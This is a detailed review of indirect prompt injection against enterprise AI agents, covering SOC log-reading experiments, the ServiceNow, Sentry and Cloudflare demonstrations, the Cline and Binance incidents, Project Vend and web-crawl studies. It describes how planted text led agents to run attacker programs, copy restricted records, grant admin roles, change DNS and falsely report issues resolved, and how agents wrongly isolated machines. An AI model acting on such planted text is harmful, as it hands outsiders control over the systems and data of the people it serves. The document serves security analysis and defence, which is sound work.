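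Llama's 44% on harmless records points to a similar problem. Some of those records listed the steps somebody had already taken to resolve an incident. An agent that repeats every command it finds in a log is dangerous even if no attacker writes to the log.

Commercial filters from Microsoft and Google and one open-source classifier each flagged at most one of the 32 records. Amazon's filter did not inspect text that tools return.

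Nguyen also let the agent's actions take effect, using a deployed detection-and-response system in which a language model reads logs and can change firewall rules without human involvement. Text in the logs led to a harmful action in three of eight scenarios, and in one of them the system blocked its own network gateway. Nguyen calls this "actuator hijacking". Eight scenarios on one installation with one model are too few to estimate a useful rate, but they show that text in a log entry can cause an outage on a deployed system.

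### Agents that over-react

A response agent that isolates machines or blocks domains on weak evidence can cause an outage even if nobody instructed it to. *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) simulated incidents in which an attacker steals a password through a phishing email, uses it, moves to other machines and tries to take data. The agent had 15 steps to search logs, read emails and alerts, and contain the attack by isolating a machine, blocking a domain or resetting an account. Four models handled 40 incidents each.

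| Model | Incidents with any containment | Incidents with a wrong containment | Wrong containments, among incidents where it acted | Containment actions that followed a check of trusted evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 83% | 37.5% |
| Gemini 3 | 75% | 57.5% | 77% | 42.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 72% | 39.2% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 70% | 54.2% |

Whenever the models acted, they correctly identified the real threat. They also acted against unrelated targets, taking a little over four wrong actions for every ten correct ones. In a real company, a defensive agent that isolated the wrong server could stop the payroll or take down a shop's website.

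Barnes concludes that Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows partial restraint because it waited until step 10.6 on average before containing anything, while GPT-5.2 acted at step 4.1. But most of Sonnet's advantage comes from the incidents in which it did nothing. When it did act, it made at least one wrong containment 72% of the time, which is close to the rate for the other models. Despite waiting longer, it checked trusted evidence about its target before only 39.2% of its actions.

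Every scenario contained planted text, so the experiment cannot fully separate over-reaction from hijacking. Barnes separately counted how often an agent used a detail that appeared only in the planted text. The rate reached 25% for text written to fit the incident and was 10% or less for cruder or more complicated text. Wrong containments were much more common, so weak evidence was probably the main cause. The instructions may also have contributed, since they listed every containment tool with examples of its use. Barnes did not test human analysts, who also sometimes isolate the wrong machine.

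Canale's simulation suggests that letting an agent act would speed up containment and leave fewer alerts to review, but miss more attacks. With a human reviewing every alert, the simulated team contained 32 attacks, with a median time of 28.7 minutes, and had 76 alerts a day to review. Automatic containment took 8.9 minutes and left six reviews a day, but contained only 17 attacks because the model had wrongly closed alerts for others. Two of the agent's 16 daily actions hit legitimate activity, such as an engineer working on an incident. This error rate is much lower than in *OpenSec*, perhaps because the agent acted only when it stated at least 80% confidence and because earlier software had already screened the alerts.

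An attacker could exploit this tendency without planting any instructions, perhaps just by generating activity that makes a healthy server look compromised. As with the forged records that Choi and colleagues tested, only the agent's evidence would be false.

### Why the studies disagree

Success rates in these experiments range from 0% to 100%, and much of the variation comes from the choice of model. *LogJack* gave every model the same records and tools, and the rate still ranged from 0% to 86.2%.

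The task can matter as much as the model. In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, text that imitated trusted output succeeded in 17% of classifications and 96% of summaries, with the same model and no defence. Nakajima varied both the model and the phrasing of the task. Four models each searched a compromised computer for suspicious scheduled tasks, under four phrasings of the analyst's request that ranged from a strict form to a casual question. Each combination had 50 trials, 800 in all, and the planted text was meant to make the agent report that it had found nothing. With Qwen3-235B, the attack never succeeded under the strict form but succeeded in 98–100% of trials under the other three. In an analysis of variance of the 16 success rates, the phrasing accounts for about 48% of the variation and the model for 33%. The rest comes from particular combinations of the two and from chance. These shares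 are based on only four models and one attack, and other choices would change them.

The two studies got different results for strict output formats. Nakajima found that a strict format held the attack success rate to 0% for three models and 12% for the fourth, and recommends it as a defence. In Pandey and Bhujang's tests, a third of the false claims of authority still succeeded in classification when the output had to fit a template. One likely reason is that they imposed the template after the model had written its answer, whereas Nakajima's strict request set out the steps and the format from the beginning. An agent can also enter the wrong verdict in the required format.

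Permission to act greatly affects some outcomes and barely affects others. When Shah told the agents to report their findings and not to fix anything, the rate fell from 53.8% to 1.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 52.5% to 0% for GPT-4o, but Llama ignored the instruction in 30% of trials. Removing the tools would have brought the rate to zero for every model, which is the argument for separating analysis from action. But Nakajima notes that restricting the agent's role blocks only the attacks that misuse its tools, not those that hide evidence or create false leads.

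An agent's permission to close alerts has to be limited separately. In a later version of Canale's pipeline, a fixed rule sent the riskiest alerts to analysts whatever the model's verdict. Of the 127 attacks that the software detected, 102 reached an analyst this way, and Gemini 4 lost none of the 25 that depended on its verdict. In three further simulations it lost four of 23. This version also used better detection software, so the rule does not explain all of the improvement over the earlier 12 lost out of 39. None of these studies varied the model, the task and the agent's permissions together, so it is not yet known how much each contributes in a working SOC.

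## Demonstrations against products that companies use

Most experiments on agents that read security logs used invented records and simulated tools. In a vulnerability demonstration, researchers instead set up a real product as a customer might, plant text where an outsider could write it, and observe what the agent does. If the agent changes a record or runs a command in response, an outsider's text can affect the company's systems through that product.

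A single success proves that an attack is possible, so researchers don't need to choose a typical configuration or report their failed attempts. They can pick whichever permissions and model make the attack work. A demonstration therefore can't show how common or damaging such attacks are.

Most of these researchers also sell defences. AppOmni, which secures business software, advertises its monitoring product in the article that reports its attack on ServiceNow's agents. Tenet Security, the company behind the two best-known demonstrations of 2026, sells software that monitors agents as they work and stops harmful actions. ServiceNow and the error-tracking company Sentry both acknowledged the behaviour reported to them, so there is less reason to doubt the demonstrations than the estimates of how many companies are exposed or the claims that existing controls are useless. Those estimates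 and claims help to sell a new product.

An earlier demonstration, EchoLeak, showed that an email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak company data without the employee clicking on anything. Copilot answers employees' questions from their mail and documents, and the attack required only that it read and answer. The security company Aim Security disclosed the attack in June 2025, and Microsoft treated it as a vulnerability in its product and fixed it on its own servers. In the later cases, the agents also had tools that could make changes, and the vendors were less willing to call the result a flaw.

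### ServiceNow's agents recruit each other

Companies use ServiceNow's software to run help desks and manage IT changes. Its AI product, Now Assist, includes agents that can pass work to one another. In November 2025, Aaron Costello, then AppOmni's chief of security research, described how an attacker could use this feature.

Costello's attacker had an ordinary account that could open tickets but not read other people's. The attacker planted text in a ticket's description, and an administrator then asked an agent that reads and categorises tickets to process the ticket. After reading the planted text, that agent called a second agent that could read, create and update records. The second agent copied the contents of a restricted ticket into the attacker's own ticket, where the attacker could read them. Both agents come with the product, and ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection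 was on throughout.

In other tests, Costello got agents to email people outside the company the contents of records and to give an attacker's account the administrator role. The role change is the most serious, because an attacker with that role no longer needs the agent. AppOmni gives no success rate for any of the tests.

Three default settings made it possible for the agents to find each other:

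- Both of the language models that customers could choose supported agent discovery, the feature that lets one agent find another to help with a task.
- ServiceNow automatically put agents in the same team if a company deployed them to the same chat channel.
- It marked each agent as discoverable when the company published it.

According to AppOmni, customers often don't realise that their agents have been grouped together. An administrator who approves a harmless ticket-reading agent may therefore not know that it can call on every other agent in the channel. Reviewing each agent's permissions separately would miss the problem, because in practice the weakest agent can use the whole team's permissions.

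Besides these defaults, AppOmni says, the attack requires the agents' tools to run without human approval. ServiceNow offers a supervised mode in which the user confirms each action, and a setting that forces supervised tools to run autonomously is off by default. The Hacker News quotes Costello as saying that organisations that don't examine their configurations closely are "likely already at risk". That may be true, but AppOmni does not report how many customers let powerful tools run unsupervised.

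The attack also succeeded despite one of the usual remedies for a confused deputy, which is to have an agent act with the permissions of whoever gave it the task. Now Assist agents do this by default, but an administrator had started the task, so the agents followed the attacker's instructions with the administrator's permissions. David C's stricter rule, under which a model's privileges drop to those of the person whose text it is processing, would have stopped the attack, because the ticket's author could neither read the restricted ticket nor assign roles. The rule would also rarely interfere with this task, since an agent seldom needs to open one ticket to categorise another.

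ServiceNow told Costello that the system worked as intended, and updated its documentation to explain the risks of these settings more clearly. Neither AppOmni nor The Hacker News mentions any change to the defaults. Costello says that the behaviour "isn't a bug in the AI" and follows from the default configuration. He and ServiceNow therefore agree about how the product behaves, but differ over whether the defaults are acceptable, given that customers have to find and change them.

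A related demonstration at DEF CON in August 2026 suggests that agents' trust in each other is also a problem outside ServiceNow. Hayes (2026), in *The Architecture of Failure*, reports that the researcher Muskan Tomar used false text in a tool's description to make one agent raise the privileges of another agent in a different environment. In that attack too, the first agent had permission to make every call.

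### Agentjacking

Coding agents write software and run commands on a developer's machine, so in many companies they carry out part of the change-management process. Many of them can fetch error reports from Sentry, a service that records faults in websites and apps. Sentry has to accept reports from any visitor's browser, so the key for sending them is public by design. Anyone who finds a company's key can use it to send a false report.

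Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) describes a test in which the company's researchers put a false remedy in fake Sentry error reports. When a developer asked an agent to investigate the open errors, the agent fetched a fake report, treated the remedy as Sentry's own advice and ran a program that Tenet controlled, with the developer's permissions. Tenet's program was harmless, but a malicious one could have taken the passwords and cloud keys stored on the machine.

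The attack worked on Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, and The Next Web's *Agentjacking* reports an 85% success rate in controlled tests. The article doesn't give the number of attempts or describe how the three agents differed, so the figure is hard to compare with rates from laboratory studies.

Tenet also counted 2,388 organisations as exposed because it could find their Sentry keys. Some of them may not use coding agents, or may not have connected them to Sentry, in which case a false report would have no effect. *Agentjacking at DEF CON 34* (Callahan, 2026) adds that 71 of the organisations had websites among the million most popular, so most of the others are probably small.

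A third figure is the number of agents that ran the test program, which Tenet's own post puts at more than 100. Hackread's *Agentjacking* instead reports more than 100 organisations, including a technology company worth about $250 billion, as does TechSpective (2026), which interviewed Tenet's chief executive, Barak Sternberg. The two counts could differ widely, since one organisation may run dozens of agents. Dividing 100 by the 2,388 exposed organisations wouldn't give a success rate, because nobody has published how many of them had an agent that read the false report.

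Even so, these runs are better evidence than the 85% rate. They took place at organisations ranging from a Fortune 500 company to independent developers, so the attack doesn't depend on a configuration Tenet built for the purpose. The program was harmless, so the runs don't show that anyone suffered a loss.

Tenet also instructed the agents to treat tool output as untrusted, but they still ran the program. According to Sternberg, an agent regards the remedy as the conclusion of its own investigation, so it doesn't apply the warning about outside data. This resembles the role confusion that Ye and colleagues measured inside models, but Sternberg is inferring the cause from the agents' behavior.

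Tenet notified Sentry on 3 June 2026. Sentry acknowledged the problem but declined to fix its root cause, which it called "technically not defensible". By 12 June it had deployed a filter that blocks one piece of text from Tenet's demonstration. The filter stops anyone who copies that demonstration exactly, but not an attacker who writes a different report. Sternberg accepts that Sentry can't solve the problem alone, but he thinks the company still bears responsibility.

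### GhostJacking

Tenet presented a second group of attacks, GhostJacking, at DEF CON on 9 August 2026. The main one concerns Cloudflare, a service that sits between a website and its visitors and blocks suspicious requests.

SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* describes an attack that plants instructions in Cloudflare's firewall logs. The attacker puts the instructions in a request, which the firewall correctly blocks and logs. When an analyst later asks an agent to review the blocked requests, the agent follows the instructions, changes the company's DNS records and reports the issue as resolved. Because DNS records direct the company's web traffic and email, both can then go to the attacker. The attack requires an agent that can read the logs and change the company's Cloudflare settings.

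Tenet says the attack worked nine times out of ten against Claude Code, which SC Media reports was running Claude Sonnet 4.6. If Tenet made only ten attempts, the result is compatible with a true success rate of about 55% to almost 100%.

The same model never ran the planted command in *LogJack*. Both results can be right, because *LogJack* used a fixed set of records, while Tenet wrote its text for one product and one task, and the software around the model also differed. The comparison suggests that a zero success rate for a fixed set of attacks is poor evidence of safety against someone who prepares an attack on a particular company.

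GhostJacking also includes attacks through two other services:

- Datadog collects logs and performance data. Tenet found more than 2,700 public keys that an outsider could use to send it false alerts. When an engineer asked Claude Code to check for errors, the agent acted on a false alert, ran the attacker's program and sent out cloud credentials.
- Sentry has an agent of its own, Seer, which analyses error reports. Seer read a false report and presented the attacker's remedy as its own finding. A coding agent trusted this analysis and ran the program.

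In the Seer attack, two agents failed together. Seer's analysis, which a designer might expect to filter out bad reports, made the false remedy more credible because the coding agent received the remedy as a finding from Sentry's product rather than a report from a stranger. Zanolini's payment checkers had the same weakness when they relied on a single forged document.

PointGuard AI's *GhostJacking Turns Trusted Security Alerts Into Agent Commands* states that all the reported attacks were controlled laboratory tests and that nobody has reported verified damage to a customer. PointGuard sells protection for agents too, so it had no commercial reason to understate the danger.

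### How many companies GhostJacking exposes

Published estimates of how many companies are exposed vary widely. Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* reports that half of the Fortune 500, or 250 companies, are vulnerable. Callahan puts the exposure through Cloudflare at about 27% of the Fortune 1000. Hayes gives the same percentage and also estimates that more than 15,000 organisations are exposed. SC Media reports that Tenet found at least 48 organisations with a potentially susceptible configuration, six of them confirmed members of the Fortune 500.

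The largest figure probably counts customers. Infosecurity Magazine also reports that 42% of Fortune 500 companies use Cloudflare and 48% use Datadog, and "half" is a fair description of either. But a company that uses Cloudflare is vulnerable only if it has also connected an agent that can both read the logs and change the settings, and the agent then follows the planted text.

The 27% figure might be an estimate of how many companies have connected an agent, but neither Callahan nor Hayes explains how it was calculated. Both write for the news site Forkast, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

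The count of 48 comes closest to what the attack requires. It is a minimum, and the true number could be much higher, since outsiders probably can't see most companies' agent connections. It covers organisations whose configuration was potentially susceptible, and does not show that Tenet attacked them or that their agents would have complied.

Separating the figures in this way makes the two Tenet cases easier to compare.

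| | Agentjacking through Sentry | GhostJacking through Cloudflare |
|---|---|---|
| Users of the service | About 4 million developers | 42% of the Fortune 500 |
| Exposed, as Tenet counted it | 2,388 organisations with a public key | At least 48 organisations with a potentially susceptible configuration |
| Tested | More than 100 agents ran the test program | Laboratory tests only; nine successes in ten against Claude Code |
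| Known to have suffered damage | None reported | None reported |

The evidence is also broader for Agentjacking than for GhostJacking, as the rows on exposure and testing show. GhostJacking may have worse consequences, because one change to the DNS records affects everyone who visits the company's website or sends it email, but so far its success rate comes from a single agent in a laboratory.

### Comparing the cases

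| Case | Who could write the text | What the agent could do | Checks that did not stop it | Who changed what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Anyone who could email an employee | Read the employee's mail and documents | Access rights, since the employee could open the data | Microsoft fixed its service |
| Now Assist | A user with permission to open tickets | Use the administrator's permissions through other agents | Access rights and ServiceNow's injection protection | ServiceNow revised its documentation |
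| Agentjacking | Anyone with the company's public Sentry key | Run programs as the developer | The developer's permissions, firewalls and security software on the machine | Sentry filtered one piece of text |
| GhostJacking (Cloudflare) | Anyone who could send the website a request | Change DNS records | The firewall and the agent's permission to change settings | Tenet says the platforms cannot close the gap themselves |

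Only the Now Assist attacker needed an account with the company, so ServiceNow could in principle trace the attack to a named user, whom the company could discipline or prosecute. In the other cases, the attacker could be anyone on the internet. The Now Assist attack is still worrying for a large company, where tens of thousands of people may be able to open a ticket but only a handful should be able to assign roles.

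Hackread quotes Tenet's summary of Agentjacking: "Every action in the chain is authorized." Tenet concludes that the only place left to stop the attack is at the agent while it runs, which is where Tenet's own product works.

Tenet's own advice shows that this conclusion is too strong. Tenet recommends blocking an agent's outgoing network connections by default and says that this alone would stop both the download of the attacker's program and the theft of data. Companies have used this ordinary network control on servers for decades, and it works without any analysis of what the agent is trying to do. The block would probably not prevent the Cloudflare attack, because the agent sends the harmful change to Cloudflare itself, which it has to be able to reach. Requiring a second person to approve DNS changes would help there, provided that this person checks the reason for the change and doesn't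 rely on the agent's report.

AppOmni also suggests comparing the task a user assigned with the tools the agent then used. This check suits Now Assist, where a request to categorise a ticket should not lead to a change in someone's role. It is less suited to Agentjacking, because a developer who asks an agent to fix an error expects it to run commands and install software.

None of these cases involved a payment or a purchase. In the closest public example, researchers from Rein Security tested the shopping assistant of one of the three largest American retailers and presented the work in August 2026. Straiker, another company that sells security for agents, lists the talk and says the researchers took customer data and manipulated purchases. The listing doesn't specify whether they planted text for the assistant to read or typed their requests into it. The test also concerned shoppers rather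 than a company's own buying, so it adds little to the limited evidence on procurement agents.

### What counts as a flaw

Researchers normally report an ordinary software vulnerability privately to the company, which then corrects its code. The vulnerability usually also gets a public number, known as a CVE, so that customers can check whether they have the fix. One problem in Tenet's DEF CON talk more or less followed this routine. Tenet had found a way for a malicious document to get data out of the restricted environment in which Anthropic's Claude Desktop runs. Anthropic corrected the flaw before the talk but did not issue a CVE.

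Tenet reported the problems with Cloudflare, Datadog and Sentry in June. It says that everything fixable was fixed, but describes what remains as "a design reality the platforms acknowledge cannot be closed at their end". This is Tenet's summary of the platforms' position, which the platforms might describe differently. Callahan notes that Agentjacking also has no CVE. A security team that relies on CVE numbers to find vulnerabilities would miss it.

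Sentry has a reasonable case for declining a deeper fix. It has to accept reports from strangers, and a genuine error report can contain code, commands and suggested remedies. To filter out false remedies, Sentry would have to judge which ones were true, the same difficulty that Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian describe for business emails. Sentry also does not run the customer's coding agent or control what it may do. As Sternberg points out, the company cannot see what happens in an agent's session once the data has left Sentry's servers.

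Besides blocking one piece of text, Sentry could label the parts of a report that came from outside, so that the software around the agent can treat them differently. The results of *SudoBench* suggest that labels would help but not fully solve the problem.

A vendor has a much weaker claim to lack control when it supplies both the data and the agent. Sentry makes Seer, so it can decide how Seer presents its conclusions, and it knows that outsiders can write the reports Seer reads. ServiceNow controls even more: the tickets, the agents, the permissions they run with and the default settings that put the agents in one team. Its best defence is that customers want agents to cooperate, and that customers can turn the feature off or require confirmation. But they can do this only if they know about the settings, and a safer default would reach more of them than documentation does.

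Responsibility could also fall to the developers of the models. Sternberg says that Anthropic can't secure every conversation because it doesn't know enough about each company's business to tell a legitimate software package from a malicious one. This is true of the model, but Anthropic and others also make the software that connects the model to a developer's machine, and they choose which actions need confirmation. They have accepted some responsibility for such software before. Google fixed the flaw that Fendley and colleagues found in its GitHub component, and Anthropic was among the companies that paid them rewards. Microsoft, by contrast, did not consider LevelBlue's finding about planted text in logs urgent.

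These decisions don't follow a consistent rule, even though the attacks are similar. Vendors seem most willing to act when they can identify a mistake in their own component and fix it without removing a feature. Sternberg compares the situation to early cloud computing, when providers and customers took years to agree on a shared responsibility model, which divides security tasks between the company that runs the servers and the company that uses them. He says there is no such agreement yet for AI agents.

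In the meantime, the customer has to deal with the consequences. In IANS's *'Ghostjacking' Shows How Attackers Can Turn Trusted Data Into AI Commands* (2026), the security adviser Jeff Brown warns that a regulated company could be found to have failed to control changes to its systems, and lack the evidence to assess how serious the failure was. If the agent had used an employee's credentials, the company would also have to decide who was responsible for the change. In the Cloudflare case, that could be the analyst, who had only asked for a review of some blocked traffic.

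## Recorded incidents, field measurements and surveys

Researchers wrote the planted text in the product demonstrations, so those cases can't show what criminals do. The evidence about real attackers varies widely in quality. A case is confirmed if the victim or an authority has acknowledged it, reported if it rests on a researcher's account, and unsupported if nobody can trace it to a victim or a first-hand source. Parts of one event can get different grades, because a company may confirm a theft without confirming how the thief got in.

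### The Cline release

Cline, which makes an open-source coding agent, used an AI agent to sort the problem reports that anyone could file on its GitHub page. In February 2026, the security researcher Adnan Khan disclosed that text in such a report could redirect the agent and expose the credentials Cline used to publish its software. Eight days later, somebody used a stolen credential to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line program, which installed OpenClaw on developers' machines. People downloaded it about 4,000 times in the roughly eight hours it was available.

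Cline confirmed the unauthorised release and the compromised credential. The link to planted text is best graded as reported, since the claim comes mainly from Khan and the security company Snyk, but it is strong because the theft followed so soon after Khan described a way to commit it. The attack reached thousands of machines but did relatively little harm because the program it delivered, OpenClaw, is legitimate. The same access could have delivered a malicious program.

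The triage agent had no permission to publish software, but it shared infrastructure with the process that did, so reviewing the agent's permissions alone would not have revealed the danger. Fendley and colleagues counted thousands of workflows of this type.

### The Binance theft

The cryptocurrency exchange Binance lost far more in October 2026, and its attackers used an AI tool, but the case for goal hijacking is much weaker. Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, summarises the incident report that Binance published on 3 November:

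- In June, an engineer on the wallet team downloaded a compromised developer tool. Binance noticed the infection and gave him a new computer and new login details, but by then the attackers knew what he did and whom he worked with.
- In September, a supposed project director at an invented company contacted a second engineer, who was looking for a new job. After several interviews, the engineer downloaded a coding test that contained malware.
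- On 20 October, the attackers used his computer and an internal AI tool to gain control of the systems of two wallet developers.
- On 29 October, they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that signs wallet transactions. Within four minutes they had emptied five wallets of 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP, and they then moved on to other currencies.

Binance confirmed the theft in its *Security Incident Update* of 30 October, which put the total at around $6.3 billion and blamed an engineer's compromised laptop, without mentioning AI. Binance later reported that the tool was involved, although Makhana Mornings' *Binance’s incident report puts developer access in focus* (2026) notes that this account is still subject to investigation and independent review.

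Nothing in these accounts indicates that planted text redirected the tool. An attacker who controls an engineer's computer can probably open the company's AI tool and make requests as that engineer. The tool would then be doing what its apparent user asked, so the attack would be closer to credential theft than to goal hijacking. The public record doesn't rule out that the attackers instead planted text for the tool to read or took an access key that it held.

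Binance rebuilt systems and withdrew the affected engineers' credentials, according to *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (Cabral, 2026). This is what one would expect after a theft of credentials, but it is only weak evidence about the tool, since a company would do the same after almost any intrusion.

Security executive Ori Segal argued in The Jerusalem Post that the tool was the only new part of the attack and that the other steps needed no AI. The case shows that an internal AI tool can help an intruder get from one employee's computer to another's. Until Binance publishes what the attackers asked the tool to do and how, the case shouldn't appear in a count of hijacked agents.

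### The $5 million procurement story

Articles about agent security repeat a story that, if true, would be the most important case for procurement. In the story, an attacker spends several weeks sending a manufacturer's purchasing agent helpful-sounding clarifications of its spending authority. The agent starts treating large purchases as within its authority to approve without human review, and approves $5 million in false orders.

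The story is unsupported. It has no named victim or known original report, the manufacturer has not come forward, and the usual versions cite no court case, regulator or investigator.

The method is plausible, because Pulipaka and colleagues showed that a false memory planted in one session can change what an assistant does in a later one. But the story leaves out most of the details an investigator would want. Placing an order doesn't transfer money, so somebody still had to send invoices, and the company had to pay them without noticing that no goods had arrived. A loss of this size would normally leave traces, such as an insurance claim or a lawsuit against whoever owned the receiving accounts. The agencies' procurement scenario is just as hypothetical, but they present it as an illustration.

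### Project Vend

In 2025, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs let a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month, and the shop lost money. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, found suppliers, set prices and talked to customers over Slack. No criminal was involved, but Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that employees talked the agent into issuing many discount codes and giving some items away, including a tungsten cube. It also agreed to a discount for Anthropic employees, even though they were nearly all of its customers.

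In a second phase, Anthropic used newer models and added another agent as chief executive, partly to restrain Claudius. Discounts fell by about 80%. But when Claudius asked to treat a customer leniently, the chief executive agreed about eight times as often as it refused. This is a small practical example of the weakness in having one agent approve another's requests.

The Wall Street Journal ran a version of the shop in its newsroom in late 2025. Its reporters persuaded the agent to give away stock, and one produced forged board documents to overrule the agent acting as chief executive. The business ended more than $1,000 in debt.

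Most of this was direct persuasion by customers, who were entitled to ask Claudius for discounts. Claudius knew that it was talking to customers and had the authority to set prices, but it made poor decisions about their requests. In indirect prompt injection, by contrast, the attacker plants text in material such as an invoice or a log and has no right to ask the agent for anything. A defence that stops an agent from obeying commands in documents would not have helped Claudius, except perhaps against the forged board documents.

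A supplier who negotiates with a purchasing agent is in much the same position as Claudius's customers, so Project Vend may be a better guide to procurement than many experiments with planted text. It is limited as evidence because the customers were playing, the sums were tiny, the shop had few of the controls that a finance department would impose, and the models are now old.

### Planted text on the public web

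In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) looked for instructions planted in web pages. They searched 1.2 billion addresses from an October 2025 copy of the web made by Common Crawl, a public archive, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. They then removed tutorials and news articles about the subject from the matches, which left 9,676 pages with planted instructions, or about one in 124,000. Two search services for internet-connected machines supplied further cases, bringing the total to 15,387.

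| Aim of the text | Instances | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce junk | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Expose a visitor as an AI | 3,096 | 245 |
| Override the task, for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

Some instances have more than one aim, so the rows add up to more than the total. The sites' own operators placed nearly four-fifths of the text, and many of them seem to want to keep AI crawlers away. Only 13 instances were attempts to steal data, and nine of those targeted only the model's system prompt. Another 157, counted under disruption, were attempts to make an agent run a command, such as one that deletes a database. The closest example to an attack on an approval process was text on 23 hosts that promoted a candidate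 to automated hiring systems.

The researchers then tested whether such text works, in 5,200 trials where 13 models summarised web pages. Compliance peaked at 8%, for smaller models that received the page as plain text. It was between 0.2% and 1.1% when the page kept its structure. These rates measure spoiled summaries, not unauthorised payments, so they can't be applied to a finance agent.

The search method also shaped the result. Khodayari and colleagues found that 99% of the instances tried to override the model's task directly, but they had searched largely for phrases that do so. Those phrases would not match a false statement that a supplier has changed banks. The study is therefore a good count of crude attempts on public pages, but it provides little evidence about the plausible lies that Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian consider harder to stop.

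Google searched the same archive in a similar way, using its Gemini model to sort the matches before people reviewed them. It too found mostly pranks, attempts to influence search results and notices to keep AI agents out. A few pages contained instructions to steal data or delete a user's files, and Google judged most of these to be experiments or pranks by individual site owners. It saw no significant use of the more advanced methods researchers published in 2025.

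Google's most quoted figure is a 32% rise in malicious cases between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no count, so this could mean a rise from 25 cases to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. It is also unclear whether more people were planting text, because a single site owner can change the total a good deal. One of the most common templates in Khodayari and colleagues' data appeared on 1,463 pages but only two hosts. A count of hosts would be more informative than a count of pages.

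Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports findings from Google and the security company Forcepoint, neither of which found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign. Forcepoint's researchers nevertheless think that templates shared between sites suggest organised tooling. That may be right for the malicious pages they examined, but sharing is weak evidence by itself, because people also copy pranks and copyright notices from each other. In Khodayari and colleagues' data, 54 templates account for 95% of all instances, and most of those are harmless or defensive.

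A larger gap in both studies is that Common Crawl contains no emails, invoices, support tickets or firewall logs, which are what enterprise automation agents mostly read. It also leaves out most social media. An attacker who wants a particular company's money has no reason to post malicious instructions on a public page when an email to the finance department would reach the agent directly.

### Attempts that become successes in the retelling

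In March 2026, Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described 12 cases from its own monitoring. Several were attempts to make an agent spend money. One page was designed to make an agent send $5,000 to a PayPal account, another to make it buy running shoes, and a third to make it take out a paid subscription.

The most relevant case targeted an approval process. A page advertising military glasses, which Unit 42 considers a scam, contained hidden text meant to make an automated advertisement reviewer accept it. The page had 24 separate injection attempts, so its owner was evidently serious. In a heading, Unit 42 calls this the first real-world bypass of AI advertisement review. That claim is unsupported, because Unit 42 writes further down that it knows of no confirmed success against a deployed reviewer.

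Unit 42 also reports that data destruction made up 14.2% of the aims it saw and unauthorised transactions 6.2%. These percentages describe what the writers wanted to happen. Unit 42 also ranks severity by the harm a successful attack would do, so a joke that asks an agent to delete its database counts as critical. Without the number of cases behind the percentages, it is hard to tell how common these attempts are.

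In 2026, the security company Zscaler found two malicious campaigns. In one, a fraudulent site posed as software documentation and tried to get AI agents to make a payment. The other tried to pass off a malicious website as legitimate. In Zscaler's own tests of 26 models, four failed to act appropriately in the first campaign and two misjudged the site in the second. Zscaler describes this as "measurable real-world impact".

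These are laboratory results for live attack pages, so SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* describes attempts to manipulate agents. But OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in its register of AI incidents, attributes financial losses to the campaigns. The entry's summary is labelled as AI-generated. *Active Exploitation Alert*, from Rescana, another security vendor, treats payments to the attackers as confirmed. Without an identified victim or a payment traced to a deceived agent, the campaigns are reported attempts, but a researcher who counted register entries would record two campaigns and a loss.

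### Tools for sale

Criminals have begun to sell software that generates emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages containing hidden instructions for AI agents. *Notes from Underground* (July 2026), from the email security company Proofpoint, which watches closed criminal forums, describes subscriptions that start at about $150 a month. In Proofpoint's examples, the aim is usually to get company files or passwords sent out.

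The calendar invitation is the most interesting of these for companies because, unlike an ordinary phishing invitation, it does not need an employee to click on anything. It can appear in the employee's calendar before they accept it, and an assistant that summarises the day's meetings will then read it.

The tools are for sale, but that does not show that they work or that anyone has bought them. Proofpoint calls the techniques experimental and doubts whether an agent would process the text in one of the PDF examples. It also writes that most reporting on prompt injection still comes from researchers rather than from attacks seen in use. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) brought the tools to wider notice in August, but it cites Proofpoint's findings, so it should not count as separate confirmation.

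Proofpoint sensibly suggests that attacks are scarce because deceiving people still pays well enough. A gang that lives off fake invoices has little reason to learn a new method while clerks keep paying them. That would change as companies hand the clerks' work to agents. A criminal paying $150 a month would need only one small fraudulent payment a year to cover much of the cost, so even a low success rate might be enough to make attacks worthwhile.

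### How many companies are exposed

Surveys disagree widely about how many companies use agents. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2025* surveyed 1,993 people in 105 countries in mid-2025. It found that 23% worked for organisations that were scaling an agent system somewhere in the business, and another 39% for organisations experimenting with one. In any single business function, such as IT or finance, no more than 10% reported scaling agents.

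SailPoint, which sells software for managing access rights, published a survey of 353 IT and security professionals in May 2025. Of those surveyed, 82% said their organisations already used AI agents.

Much of the difference probably comes from what each survey asked. An organisation where one team is trying out a coding assistant would count as using agents but not as scaling them. McKinsey's figures for individual business functions are more useful for goal hijacking, because an agent can pay a false supplier or change a firewall only if it is doing real work in finance or IT. Both surveys are more than a year old, and the figures are almost certainly higher now.

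In SailPoint's survey, 39% of respondents said that agents had accessed systems they weren't supposed to. This suggests that many agents have more access than their owners intended, which is consistent with the Cloud Security Alliance's finding that few organisations can trace agents' actions to a human sponsor across all their environments. Neither McKinsey nor SailPoint reports the most useful figure, the share of companies whose agents can release a payment or change a system without a person's approval.

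### Too few incidents, or too many?

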